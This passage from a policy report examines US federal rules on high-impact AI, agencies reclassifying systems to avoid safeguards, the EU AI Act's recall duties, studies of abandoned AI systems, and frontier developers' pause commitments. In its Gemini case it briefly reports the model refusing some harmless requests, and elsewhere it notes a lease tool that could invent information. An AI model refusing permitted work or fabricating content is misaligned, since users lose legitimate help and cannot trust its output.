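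Few agencies were using waivers. FedScoop describes one at the Department of Energy that excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the tool should not have needed a waiver. The small number of waivers could mean that most agencies complied, or that those that struggled found it easier to reclassify a system or miss the deadline.

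The agencies had plenty of warning. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse because the department knew the deadline was coming.

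### Homeland Security's late inventory

The Department of Homeland Security uses AI in consequential work, including immigration arrests. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), in January 2026 the department listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46, nearly as many as the high-impact group, were presumed high-impact, but the department determined that they were not.

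One system it did call high-impact was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. The department had used it since May 2025. As of January, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished the app's impact assessment or monitoring plan, and had not set up a fail-safe or an appeal process. ICE also started using a tool to score job applicants' resumes that month, while pre-deployment testing was still in progress.

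The department updated its inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline, and generally filled in the missing sections on risk management. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had retired four uses since January:

- ICE's "Hurricane Score", in use since February 2019, rated people from one to five on how likely they were to flee while their immigration cases continued.
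- ICE's resume-screening tool had been in use for only a few months.
- The Coast Guard's FLIR 280 HD, in operation since September 2024, detected people in distress in the water.
- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) ended a tool for developing source code, which it had not considered high-impact.

The first three were high-impact, so the rule may have contributed to their retirement, but FedScoop reports no official reason for retiring any of them. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended. Retiring the Coast Guard's tool could lead to deaths if rescuers lack an equally good replacement, and FedScoop does not report whether they have one.

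Other changes removed information about safeguards from public view without ending the use of the tools. CBP reclassified an identity tool for travelers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and erased the risk information it had previously entered. ICE moved a license plate reader back to pilot status, although the tool had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its risk entries, which had all read "in-progress". A pilot limited in scale and duration can be exempt from the minimum practices, but relabeling an operational tool as a pilot does not limit its scale or duration.

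The revisions went in both directions. The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool, Answer Engine, to high-impact and published information about its safeguards, but marked the appeal process as not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology questioned this because a screening error could get someone detained or keep them from traveling.

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. DHS's new internal policy lets its chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Bowman objects that these waivers need no independent review, public notice or expiration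 date. A waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so the officer cannot lawfully use it to avoid M-25-21, including its annual recertification and reports to OMB, but the department's own additional bans have less protection.

### Avoiding the stop by changing the label

Under the NIST framework, an organization that wants to proceed with an AI system can raise its risk tolerance. Under the federal rules, an agency can decide that the system is not high-impact, which exempts it from the minimum practices and the duty to discontinue.

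M-25-21 made the presumption easier to lift. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could lift it, after a documented risk assessment of the particular system, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now an "appropriate agency official" can make the determination and notify the chief AI officer in writing. OMB receives the determination on request, although a table at the end of the memo also lists annual reporting. The agency still has to publish a summary with its justification, which CBP apparently failed to do for its identity tool.

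Most disputes concern the phrase "a principal basis". Homeland Security argues that many of its tools merely support officers who make the decisions. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this a loophole. Froude's example is surveillance towers on the border that detect people and alert agents. The department classifies the towers as not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item". But agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

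Froude is persuasive about the towers, at least on the decision to send agents. The broader argument is that people cannot unsee an AI's output, so it always forms part of the basis for what they do next. That may be true, but the output is not necessarily a principal basis. If any influence were enough, a search engine that an officer consulted once would be high-impact. M-25-21 expressly allows for AI that contributes to an important decision without being a principal basis for it.

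The wording sets some limits on the department's argument. Vought refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one, and a system can qualify "whether there is or is not human oversight". An agency therefore has to explain what the human reviewer contributes, not just point out that one exists.

The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses in April, but its inspector general reported in September 2026 that the agency had no process for finding them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general also found that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop connects the pilot with a $300,000 contract that the agency signed with the software company Palantir in January.

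Managers said the pilot was not high-impact even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list supports that view because it includes both loans and the detection of fraud against government services. The managers might have had a better case for the pilot exemption, but the exemption would have required certification from the chief AI officer and central tracking. The agency agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including better identification of high-impact uses and a complete inventory.

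This case also shows that agencies have an incentive not to classify their systems carefully. An agency that did so faced a deadline and public questions about each system, while the Small Business Administration could report that it had nothing to fix. An inspector general can correct this by looking for systems missing from the inventory, but only after those systems are in use.

### The August 2026 memo on hiring tools

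On August 27, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring policy, applied the definition of high-impact AI to federal hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's view that AI for writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, reviewing files before an offer and analyzing hiring data is not high-impact in most instances. In its list, however, OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for employment decisions, including pre-employment screening.

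OPM reasons that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. The official's work then supplies "the decision's own justification". OPM accepts that human oversight alone would not be enough.

This reasoning works better for a job announcement that an official reads and corrects than for evaluating applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a post, an AI tool recommends 50, and an official independently reviews only those 50 files. The tool's output is then the only basis for rejecting the other 950 applicants, so by OPM's own test this use should be high-impact. To avoid that classification, the official would have to review all 1,000 files, which would take about 167 hours at ten minutes each and remove much of the reason for using the tool.

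Having humans review only the cases that AI selects protects people better in fraud detection than in hiring. In fraud detection, people the model flags get a human review before anything happens to them, and everyone else receives their benefits as usual. In hiring, applicants the tool passes over lose their chance at the job without a human review.

Even in fraud detection, a caseworker may trust the flag without checking the claim independently. The benefits agency could test for this by hiding the flag on a random sample of flagged claims. If caseworkers found fraud in 60% of flagged claims when they saw the flag but in only 30% when they did not, about half of the findings they made with the flag visible would depend on the flag. The agency could then hardly argue that the model was not a principal basis for those decisions.

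Staff cuts can also undermine the argument that a system is not high-impact because employees check its output. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports an Agriculture Department IT official's view that cuts make it untenable to keep a human in the loop. An agency that excluded a system from the high-impact category on this basis should reconsider when those employees leave. M-24-10 required agencies to reassess such determinations after significant changes, whereas under M-25-21, chief AI officers "may" revisit them.

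### The agencies' reply

Some officials say agencies had labeled too many AI uses high-impact. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had assumed any use of AI in hiring fell under the stricter rules. OPM argues that failing to adopt AI may be reducing the efficiency and quality of federal hiring.

Some reclassifications support this view. The two Energy Department uses were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An office assistant that summarizes meetings is not normally a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Requiring an impact assessment and an appeal process for it would take staff away from reviewing systems that do affect people. This view is less convincing for tools that recommend which applicants to hire or flag borrowers for fraud.

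OPM also reminded agencies that a high-impact designation "is not a prohibition on adoption". Agencies therefore have less reason to reclassify doubtful systems, because they can keep using a high-impact tool if they test it, monitor it and offer appeals. Anex-Ries welcomed OPM's clearer instructions but worried that these safeguards would not cover tools with a large influence on hiring.

When an agency publishes its reason for reclassifying an AI system, outsiders can distinguish a corrected mistake from an evasion. When Homeland Security reclassified a visa database, it said that the system was an advanced search function and that its outputs were not a principal basis for any decision. A critic can dispute this because officers use the database's facial recognition to detect fraud. CBP gave no reason for the change to its identity tool, so no one can properly assess that change.

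### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places comparable duties on private companies as well as public bodies. Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not conform to the act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall aims to get it back from existing ones or take it out of use. Article 26 requires an organization that uses a high-risk system to suspend use if it has reason to believe that following the provider's instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

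Under Article 79, a national authority that evaluates a risky system and finds that it breaks the act's rules must also require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less where other EU product law requires it. If the operator misses the deadline, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its national market. M-25-21 has no equivalent outside regulator, and an agency largely judges its own compliance.

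The EU act also deals more directly with relabeling. A provider can conclude that a system on the act's list of high-risk uses is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But a listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk. Under Article 80, an authority can overrule the provider's classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the act's requirements.

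These duties do not yet fully apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The enforcement chapter appears to have kept its original date of August 2, 2026. Authorities can therefore already act against practices the act bans, but they will have few high-risk requirements to enforce until the postponed duties apply.

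## Organizations that withdrew or halted AI systems

Many organizations that M-25-21 does not bind have stopped using AI systems anyway, among them private companies, US states and foreign governments. Three studies have collected such cases.

### Studies of cancelled and abandoned systems

For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues looked for automated decision systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. In 2020 they asked experts for examples and searched news reports, government documents and organizations' websites in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the UK and the United States. They found 61 systems, 32 of them in policing and law. They then studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

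Of the 61 cases, 18 were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, that appeared to come before any use. Public bodies stopped 31 of the other 43 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot, and only three during development or investigation.

The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to influence each decision. The most common was doubt among officials or politicians that the system was effective, which contributed to 31 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26, critical media investigations to 24, legal action to 19, and government concerns about privacy, fairness or bias to 13. Whether a system achieves its purpose, which the first half of MANAGE 1.1 covers, therefore seems to matter a great deal in practice.

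*The Fall of an Algorithm* examines 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, found through incident databases, earlier research and conversations with experts. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, but this count includes any product that even one customer had dropped. It includes the predictive policing product PredPol, for example, although only some of the dozens of US cities that had contracts for it gave it up.

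Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems. Courts and government agencies that used existing law to end a system took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for Medicaid beneficiaries in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to obtain a settlement over the state's formula for home care. Publicity could end a system faster. Oregon had spent four years on a pilot to predict child maltreatment, and decided to halt it two weeks after an Associated Press story.

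In the most recent of the three studies, *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and identified 91 cases from 2016 to 2025 in which an organization had abandoned a system. In 77 of them, the system was already deployed. Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or surveillance, contributed to 81 of the abandonments. Problems with development or performance contributed to only 23 according to the study's table, or 26 according to its text.

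Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who build or oversee AI. The 28 eligible participants described 12 abandoned projects and another five that they thought their organizations should have abandoned. Development problems were relevant to 14 of these 17 projects, lack of resources to nine and ethical concerns to three. Only one of the 12 abandoned projects ended at the deployment stage.

The difference between the database and the survey suggests that public records misrepresent why AI projects end. When a company gives up because it can't label its data, there is no customer complaint or news story, so public records contain far fewer of these failures than scandals. The survey helps correct this, but it is very small, and the researchers recruited participants through professional networks and open calls.

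None of the three studies can show what share of AI projects organizations stop, because nobody has a list of all the projects they start. Chappidi and Singh's 91 cases also exclude systems that were halted but later returned. The other two studies relied heavily on public information, and *The Fall of an Algorithm* acknowledges that shareholder pressure or poor financial projections may have influenced decisions without appearing in that information.

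### Seven well-known cases

The table groups seven cases by why the AI system was withdrawn or halted: failure to achieve its purpose, harm or error in use, or action by a regulator or court. The last column gives the part of the NIST framework that best fits each case, although some cases predate the framework.

| System | Who found the problem | Time from first known warning to halt | What came next | Closest NIST provision |
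|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure to achieve the purpose** | | | | |
| Amazon's recruiting tool | Amazon | About two years, from 2015 to early 2017 | A much reduced version and a new project | MANAGE 1.1 |
| Zillow's home-buying program | Zillow | Weeks, from October to November 2021 | Permanent closure | MANAGE 1.1 |
| **Harm or error in use** | | | | |
| Gemini's images of people | Users | Days, in February 2024 | Return after about six months | MANAGE 2.4 |
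| Apple's news summaries | News organizations | About a month, from December 2024 to January 2025 | Return in test software after about six months | MANAGE 2.4 |
| **Regulator or court** | | | | |
| Cruise's robotaxis | California regulators, after a crash | 22 days from the crash, in October 2023 | Recall, penalties and the end of funding | MEASURE 2.6 |
| SyRI, a Dutch fraud detection system | Activists and a court | Unclear; in use from 2014 to 2020 | Cancellation | GOVERN 1.1 |
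| Rite Aid's facial recognition | Outsiders, including the FTC | Unclear | Five-year ban from December 2023 | MANAGE 1.3 |

The companies acted fastest on faults in consumer products. *The Fall of an Algorithm* describes a similar pattern, in which consumer products were withdrawn more quickly than systems that organizations used to judge people who might not know about them. Users can easily share a wrong picture on a phone, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved. It is also much easier to switch off one feature of an app than to replace a benefits system. However, these are famous cases, so they are weak evidence of how long organizations usually take.

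### Systems that failed to achieve their purpose

Amazon began building its recruiting tool in 2014. Dastin (2018) reports in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that a team in Edinburgh created 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned from resumes Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men, and scored candidates from one to five stars.

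By 2015 Amazon had realized that its recruiting tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the models neutral to those terms but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 because executives had lost hope for the project.

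Amazon noticed the bias first, but the team kept working on the tool for about two years afterward. The tool's failure to find good candidates appears to have been a bigger reason for ending the project. The team could have identified both problems in an early go/no-go decision under the NIST framework by asking whether past resumes were a sound guide to who would do a job well.

The public learned of the project only in October 2018, from five people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. Amazon said recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations. The company later used a much weaker version for routine tasks such as removing duplicate candidate profiles, and one source said a new team was trying automated screening again with a focus on diversity.

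Zillow's failure was more public and more expensive. The property website's Zillow Offers program bought, renovated and sold homes. In October 2021 the company stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog of renovations, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). On November 2 it announced it would close the program for good. Chief executive Rich Barton explained that the unpredictability in forecasting home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

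Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032. The write-down averages about $31,000 per home bought that quarter. Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so an error of roughly 8% of the price was enough to cause a loss this large. The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter and planned to cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 employees.

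Zillow in effect determined that its system no longer achieved its purpose. It made the decision itself and did not present a repair as a reason to continue. But it decided late. Like Knight Capital, Zillow built up a large position before it stopped, and a preset limit on unsold homes or forecast errors could have slowed its buying earlier. Zillow blamed forecasting in general rather than a faulty model, so the case is weaker evidence about AI than about a business that depended on accurate predictions.

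The German state of Baden-Württemberg tried the predictive policing system PRECOBS and invited an independent external evaluation before deciding whether to adopt it. Redden and colleagues report that the evaluation informed the state's decision not to go ahead, and they recommend outside review as good practice. The evaluation corresponds to the independent assessment in NIST's MEASURE 1.3, and the decision to the determination in MANAGE 1.1 about whether to proceed, though the state acted years before either provision existed.

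Some less prominent examples come from the survey that Chappidi and Singh published in 2026. The participants did not name their organizations, and the study doesn't date the decisions:

- One organization stopped building its own language model during evaluation. It lacked enough computing power or data to justify the project, and outsourcing was cheaper or easier.
- Another gave up a system for identifying high-risk labor operations while still defining the problem. It would have been hard to establish which fishing vessels were really breaking the rules.
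- A research group reached the evaluation stage before realizing that a colleague's preferred method was not scientifically rigorous.

These organizations found the problems themselves and stopped before the systems went into service. But stopping during evaluation wastes more work than stopping at the start, and the research group might have found the weakness in its method before building anything. Many participants also said their organizations would probably return to abandoned projects, for example if they had more time or staff.

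Another participant warned early on that a system for extracting details from leases could invent information, but the client wanted a solution that used AI, and the project continued.

### Harm or error that people saw in use

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024. The company paused the generation of images of people on February 22, after historically inaccurate ones went viral, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

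The next day, Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, so the model overcompensated. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Google switched off only the part of the feature that had failed, so users could still make pictures of other things. Under MANAGE 2.4, this counts as deactivating a component whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. Google would probably have found the fault by testing historical prompts before launch, in line with MEASURE 2.3, since ordinary users found it within weeks.

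Raghavan promised extensive testing before Gemini would generate images of people again. The feature returned in August 2024, at first in English for paying users. Google's *New in Gemini* described technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming. The feature did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people or any depictions of minors. Google published no test results and no maximum error rate for the feature, so outsiders could not judge whether the repair was sufficient. The gradual return limited how many people would see any remaining faults.

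Apple took longer to act. Its iPhone software used AI to condense several notifications into one. In December 2024, its summary of BBC News alerts included the false statement that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murder, had shot himself. The notification appeared to come from the BBC, which complained to Apple that month.

According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to clarify that AI had written the summaries. Critics thought this was inadequate. After another error, in a summary of Washington Post stories, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps.

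A label would have made readers more cautious but left the false headline on their screens. It also would have done little to protect the reputation of the BBC, which had no control over the feature. OpenAI also tried a partial remedy for GPT-4o, but rolled the model back within a day or so.

Reporters Without Borders, a group that defends press freedom, wanted Apple to keep its AI news summaries off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No language model can meet that standard, and human editors also make mistakes. A maximum error rate would have been a more useful condition, with a stricter limit for summaries that accuse someone of a crime or report a death.

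Apple restored the summaries in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025, as AppleInsider reported, and in the public version that autumn. Users who enabled them for news now saw a warning about possible errors, and each summary carried a label. Apple revealed little about any changes to the underlying models. In *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, 9to5Mac's reviewer had seen about one error a week in the old version and recalled none in the new one. This is encouraging but reflects only one person's experience on one phone.

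Google and Apple could both withdraw a feature quickly, which is most of what MANAGE 2.4 requires, but they relied on the public to tell them when to do so. Neither has shown that it had decided in advance what error rate would trigger a halt.

### Systems that regulators and courts stopped

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her while pulling over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet on the road after an earlier collision with a fire truck, according to InsideEVs.

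Cruise met with the California DMV on October 3 but did not disclose the car's pullover maneuver. In its order on driverless testing, the DMV found that the maneuver had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it, and that the omission made it harder for the department to evaluate the cars. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date for the suspension.

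Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide, which California's order could not require. About a month after the crash, it recalled all 950 of its vehicles. The company later agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). It also admitted submitting a false record to influence the federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). In December 2024, General Motors announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

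A self-driving car normally pulls over to make itself safe, but in this crash pulling over may have added to the pedestrian's injuries. The case therefore falls under MEASURE 2.6, which requires a system to be able to fail safely. MANAGE 4.3, which covers communicating incidents and errors, also applies, because a regulator that relies on a company's account of a crash may let a dangerous system keep running if the company leaves something out.

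The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment began using System Risk Indication (SyRI) in 2014 to look for possible fraud. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI violated the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights and that the government must stop using it.

The system could still have been unlawful with a more accurate model, even if it had met the ministry's own fraud targets, because the ruling was not based on a missed accuracy target. The closest NIST provision is GOVERN 1.1, under which an organization understands and manages its legal obligations.

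*The Fall of an Algorithm* states that the system in the Dutch case falsely predicted that thousands of low-income residents had committed fraud. This seems to confuse SyRI with the separate childcare benefits scandal, which involved the tax agency. The study also mentions €30,000 payments to falsely accused families, which appear to belong to that scandal too.

In December 2023 the FTC banned the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, saying the company had deployed it without reasonable safeguards. The case concerned use between 2012 and 2020, so the ban mainly prevents Rite Aid from resuming use. Under MANAGE 1.3, Rite Aid should have planned for serious risks, such as a false match leading staff to accuse an innocent shopper.

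A court order against one user can leave the supplier free to sell the same technology elsewhere. *The Fall of an Algorithm* reports that after courts ruled against an algorithm Arkansas used to allocate home care, the state paid the settlement and the vendor paid nothing. A product can also return under another name. One month after Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, its developer renamed itself Geolitica.

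Legal action can force a reluctant organization to stop, but people may suffer for years first. Australia's automated system for recovering alleged welfare overpayments, known as robodebt, made recipients prove that they did not owe the money. It operated for nearly four years despite critical reviews, news coverage and legal challenges. Agencies can also be unprepared for a sudden ruling. After courts struck down algorithms that assessed eligibility for care, officials rushed to create replacements, for example by training human assessors. A fallback plan would have made it easier to obey the courts and kept care available while the new assessors learned the job.

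### Whether voluntary frameworks cause withdrawals

No organization in the cases above, or in the three studies' published accounts, appears to have named the NIST AI RMF as its reason for withdrawing or halting an AI system. If the framework leads organizations to withdraw systems, one might expect some of them to cite it.

Amazon, Zillow and the Dutch government could not have cited the framework because they stopped before NIST published it. Redden and colleagues also finished collecting their 61 cases more than two years before it appeared. Google, Apple and Cruise acted later and could have cited it. Google pointed to inaccurate and offensive images, Apple said only that it was working on improvements, and Cruise stopped after regulators had intervened.

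An organization's stated reasons for withdrawing an AI system may not be its real ones. *The Fall of an Algorithm* found that relatively few owners publicly explained why they had abandoned a system. When Stanford University withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics said could spread misinformation, a university spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. A company that followed the framework might likewise give a commercial reason for withdrawing a product, because that is less embarrassing than admitting the product was unsafe.

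The studies were also poorly suited to detecting the framework's influence. Chappidi and Singh based their survey questions on a list of factors that included regulation, liability and intellectual property, but no voluntary framework. A framework might also have its main effect before launch, when an organization can drop a bad idea without telling anyone.

There is still reason to doubt that the effect is large, because a framework can't have much influence where organizations don't formally decide whether to abandon a project. Most participants in the survey reported no specific process for making that decision, and one said their organization needed a centralized AI strategy. Chappidi and Singh add that very few responsible AI tools present abandonment as an acceptable choice, and that those that mention it often give no conditions for it. NIST's cease clause does give examples of such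 conditions.

A regulator's influence is easier to establish, as when Cruise lost its permits on October 24. But Cruise halted operations in other states voluntarily, and may have done so to protect its reputation or to avoid further orders.

Better evidence for the framework would be a case where an organization adopted a dated risk limit because of the AI RMF, then halted a system that exceeded it. Researchers could also compare similar organizations that do and do not use the framework by counting the projects each drops before launch. Microsoft could help now by saying whether the framework influenced its decisions not to build certain applications.

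## Frontier developers' promises to pause, compared with the NIST clause

Under the cease clause, each organization sets its own limit. Several frontier developers have published theirs in safety policies that list the abilities a model must not have unless certain safeguards are in place.

### The parts of a conditional pause commitment

A conditional pause commitment combines a capability threshold, a test for it, a set of required safeguards, and a promise to halt if the safeguards are missing. Suppose a developer fears that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its policy might work like this:

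- The threshold is the ability to give significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree.
- The test is a trial in which novices plan the work with and without the model, and experts grade the plans.
- The required safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests and security that keeps thieves from copying the model.
- If the model crosses the threshold before the safeguards work, the company halts release, further training, or both.

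Halting only a model's release would not stop a thief from copying the model or prevent harm while the company's own staff use it.

The test also has to come early enough to catch a model before it becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first policy required new tests whenever "effective compute", a measure of computing power adjusted for better training methods, had grown fourfold. It also required a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed and one that would be dangerous, so a developer that tested on schedule would have a 1.5-fold margin. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure.

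METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found conditions for halting development in eight of them (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA), but none in the policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver or xAI. The count predates important changes that Anthropic and Meta made to their policies in 2026.

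### Anthropic's 2023 policy and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. This requirement followed from the rule that Anthropic could not move to the next level without that level's safeguards.

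In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made a similar promise when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

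Like the cease clause, the Seoul text covers both development and deployment, and it shares the weakness of letting each company set its own thresholds. But it requires the companies to publish those thresholds, which NIST does not. It was also a public promise by named companies, so anyone can compare their later conduct with it.

### How Anthropic's pause wording changed

Anthropic's promise changed little in the first revisions. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made the tests and safeguards more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm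 unless safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

The decisive change came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

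The two lists differ most on AI that could automate AI research. For the industry, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends security that could withstand most attacks by capable state hackers. Its own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic checks of its models' behavior, and published reports. These measures are useful, but Anthropic does not guarantee that they would meet the standard it recommends.

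Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The policy describes a collective action problem in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it dropped the promise before having to make such a pause.

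A personal post published the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the update by arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not later abandon its commitments.

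In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees making that comparison more than a dozen times and inviting outsiders to hold the company accountable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless.

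The defense is right about the text. However, the promise was valuable because people expected Anthropic to keep it even when doing so became hard, and a clause that permits withdrawal under competitive pressure removes the promise in just those conditions. The comment about employees is one person's recollection, but the post's own admission supports it. The conclusion that all such promises are worthless goes too far, since a company can keep a promise it is free to withdraw.

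The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for competition. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company define its own thresholds, but a threshold that changes whenever rivals advance gives the public little assurance.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it may pause even when no specific commitment requires it. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

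### What the current policies require

**Anthropic** promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, provided that automated research is a plausible cause and progress seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

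Anthropic would delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

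These promises don't cover the case that worries people most, in which a rival with poor safeguards is close behind. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the promises don't cover. The promises also don't apply to a model that can help amateurs make known biological weapons but cannot automate research. For that danger, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections.

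The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether to proceed. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the risk report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. This is a sensible precaution because the argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue.

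Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, whether or not it has found any danger, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A fixed wait is easy to check, but two weeks may not be enough to find a problem.

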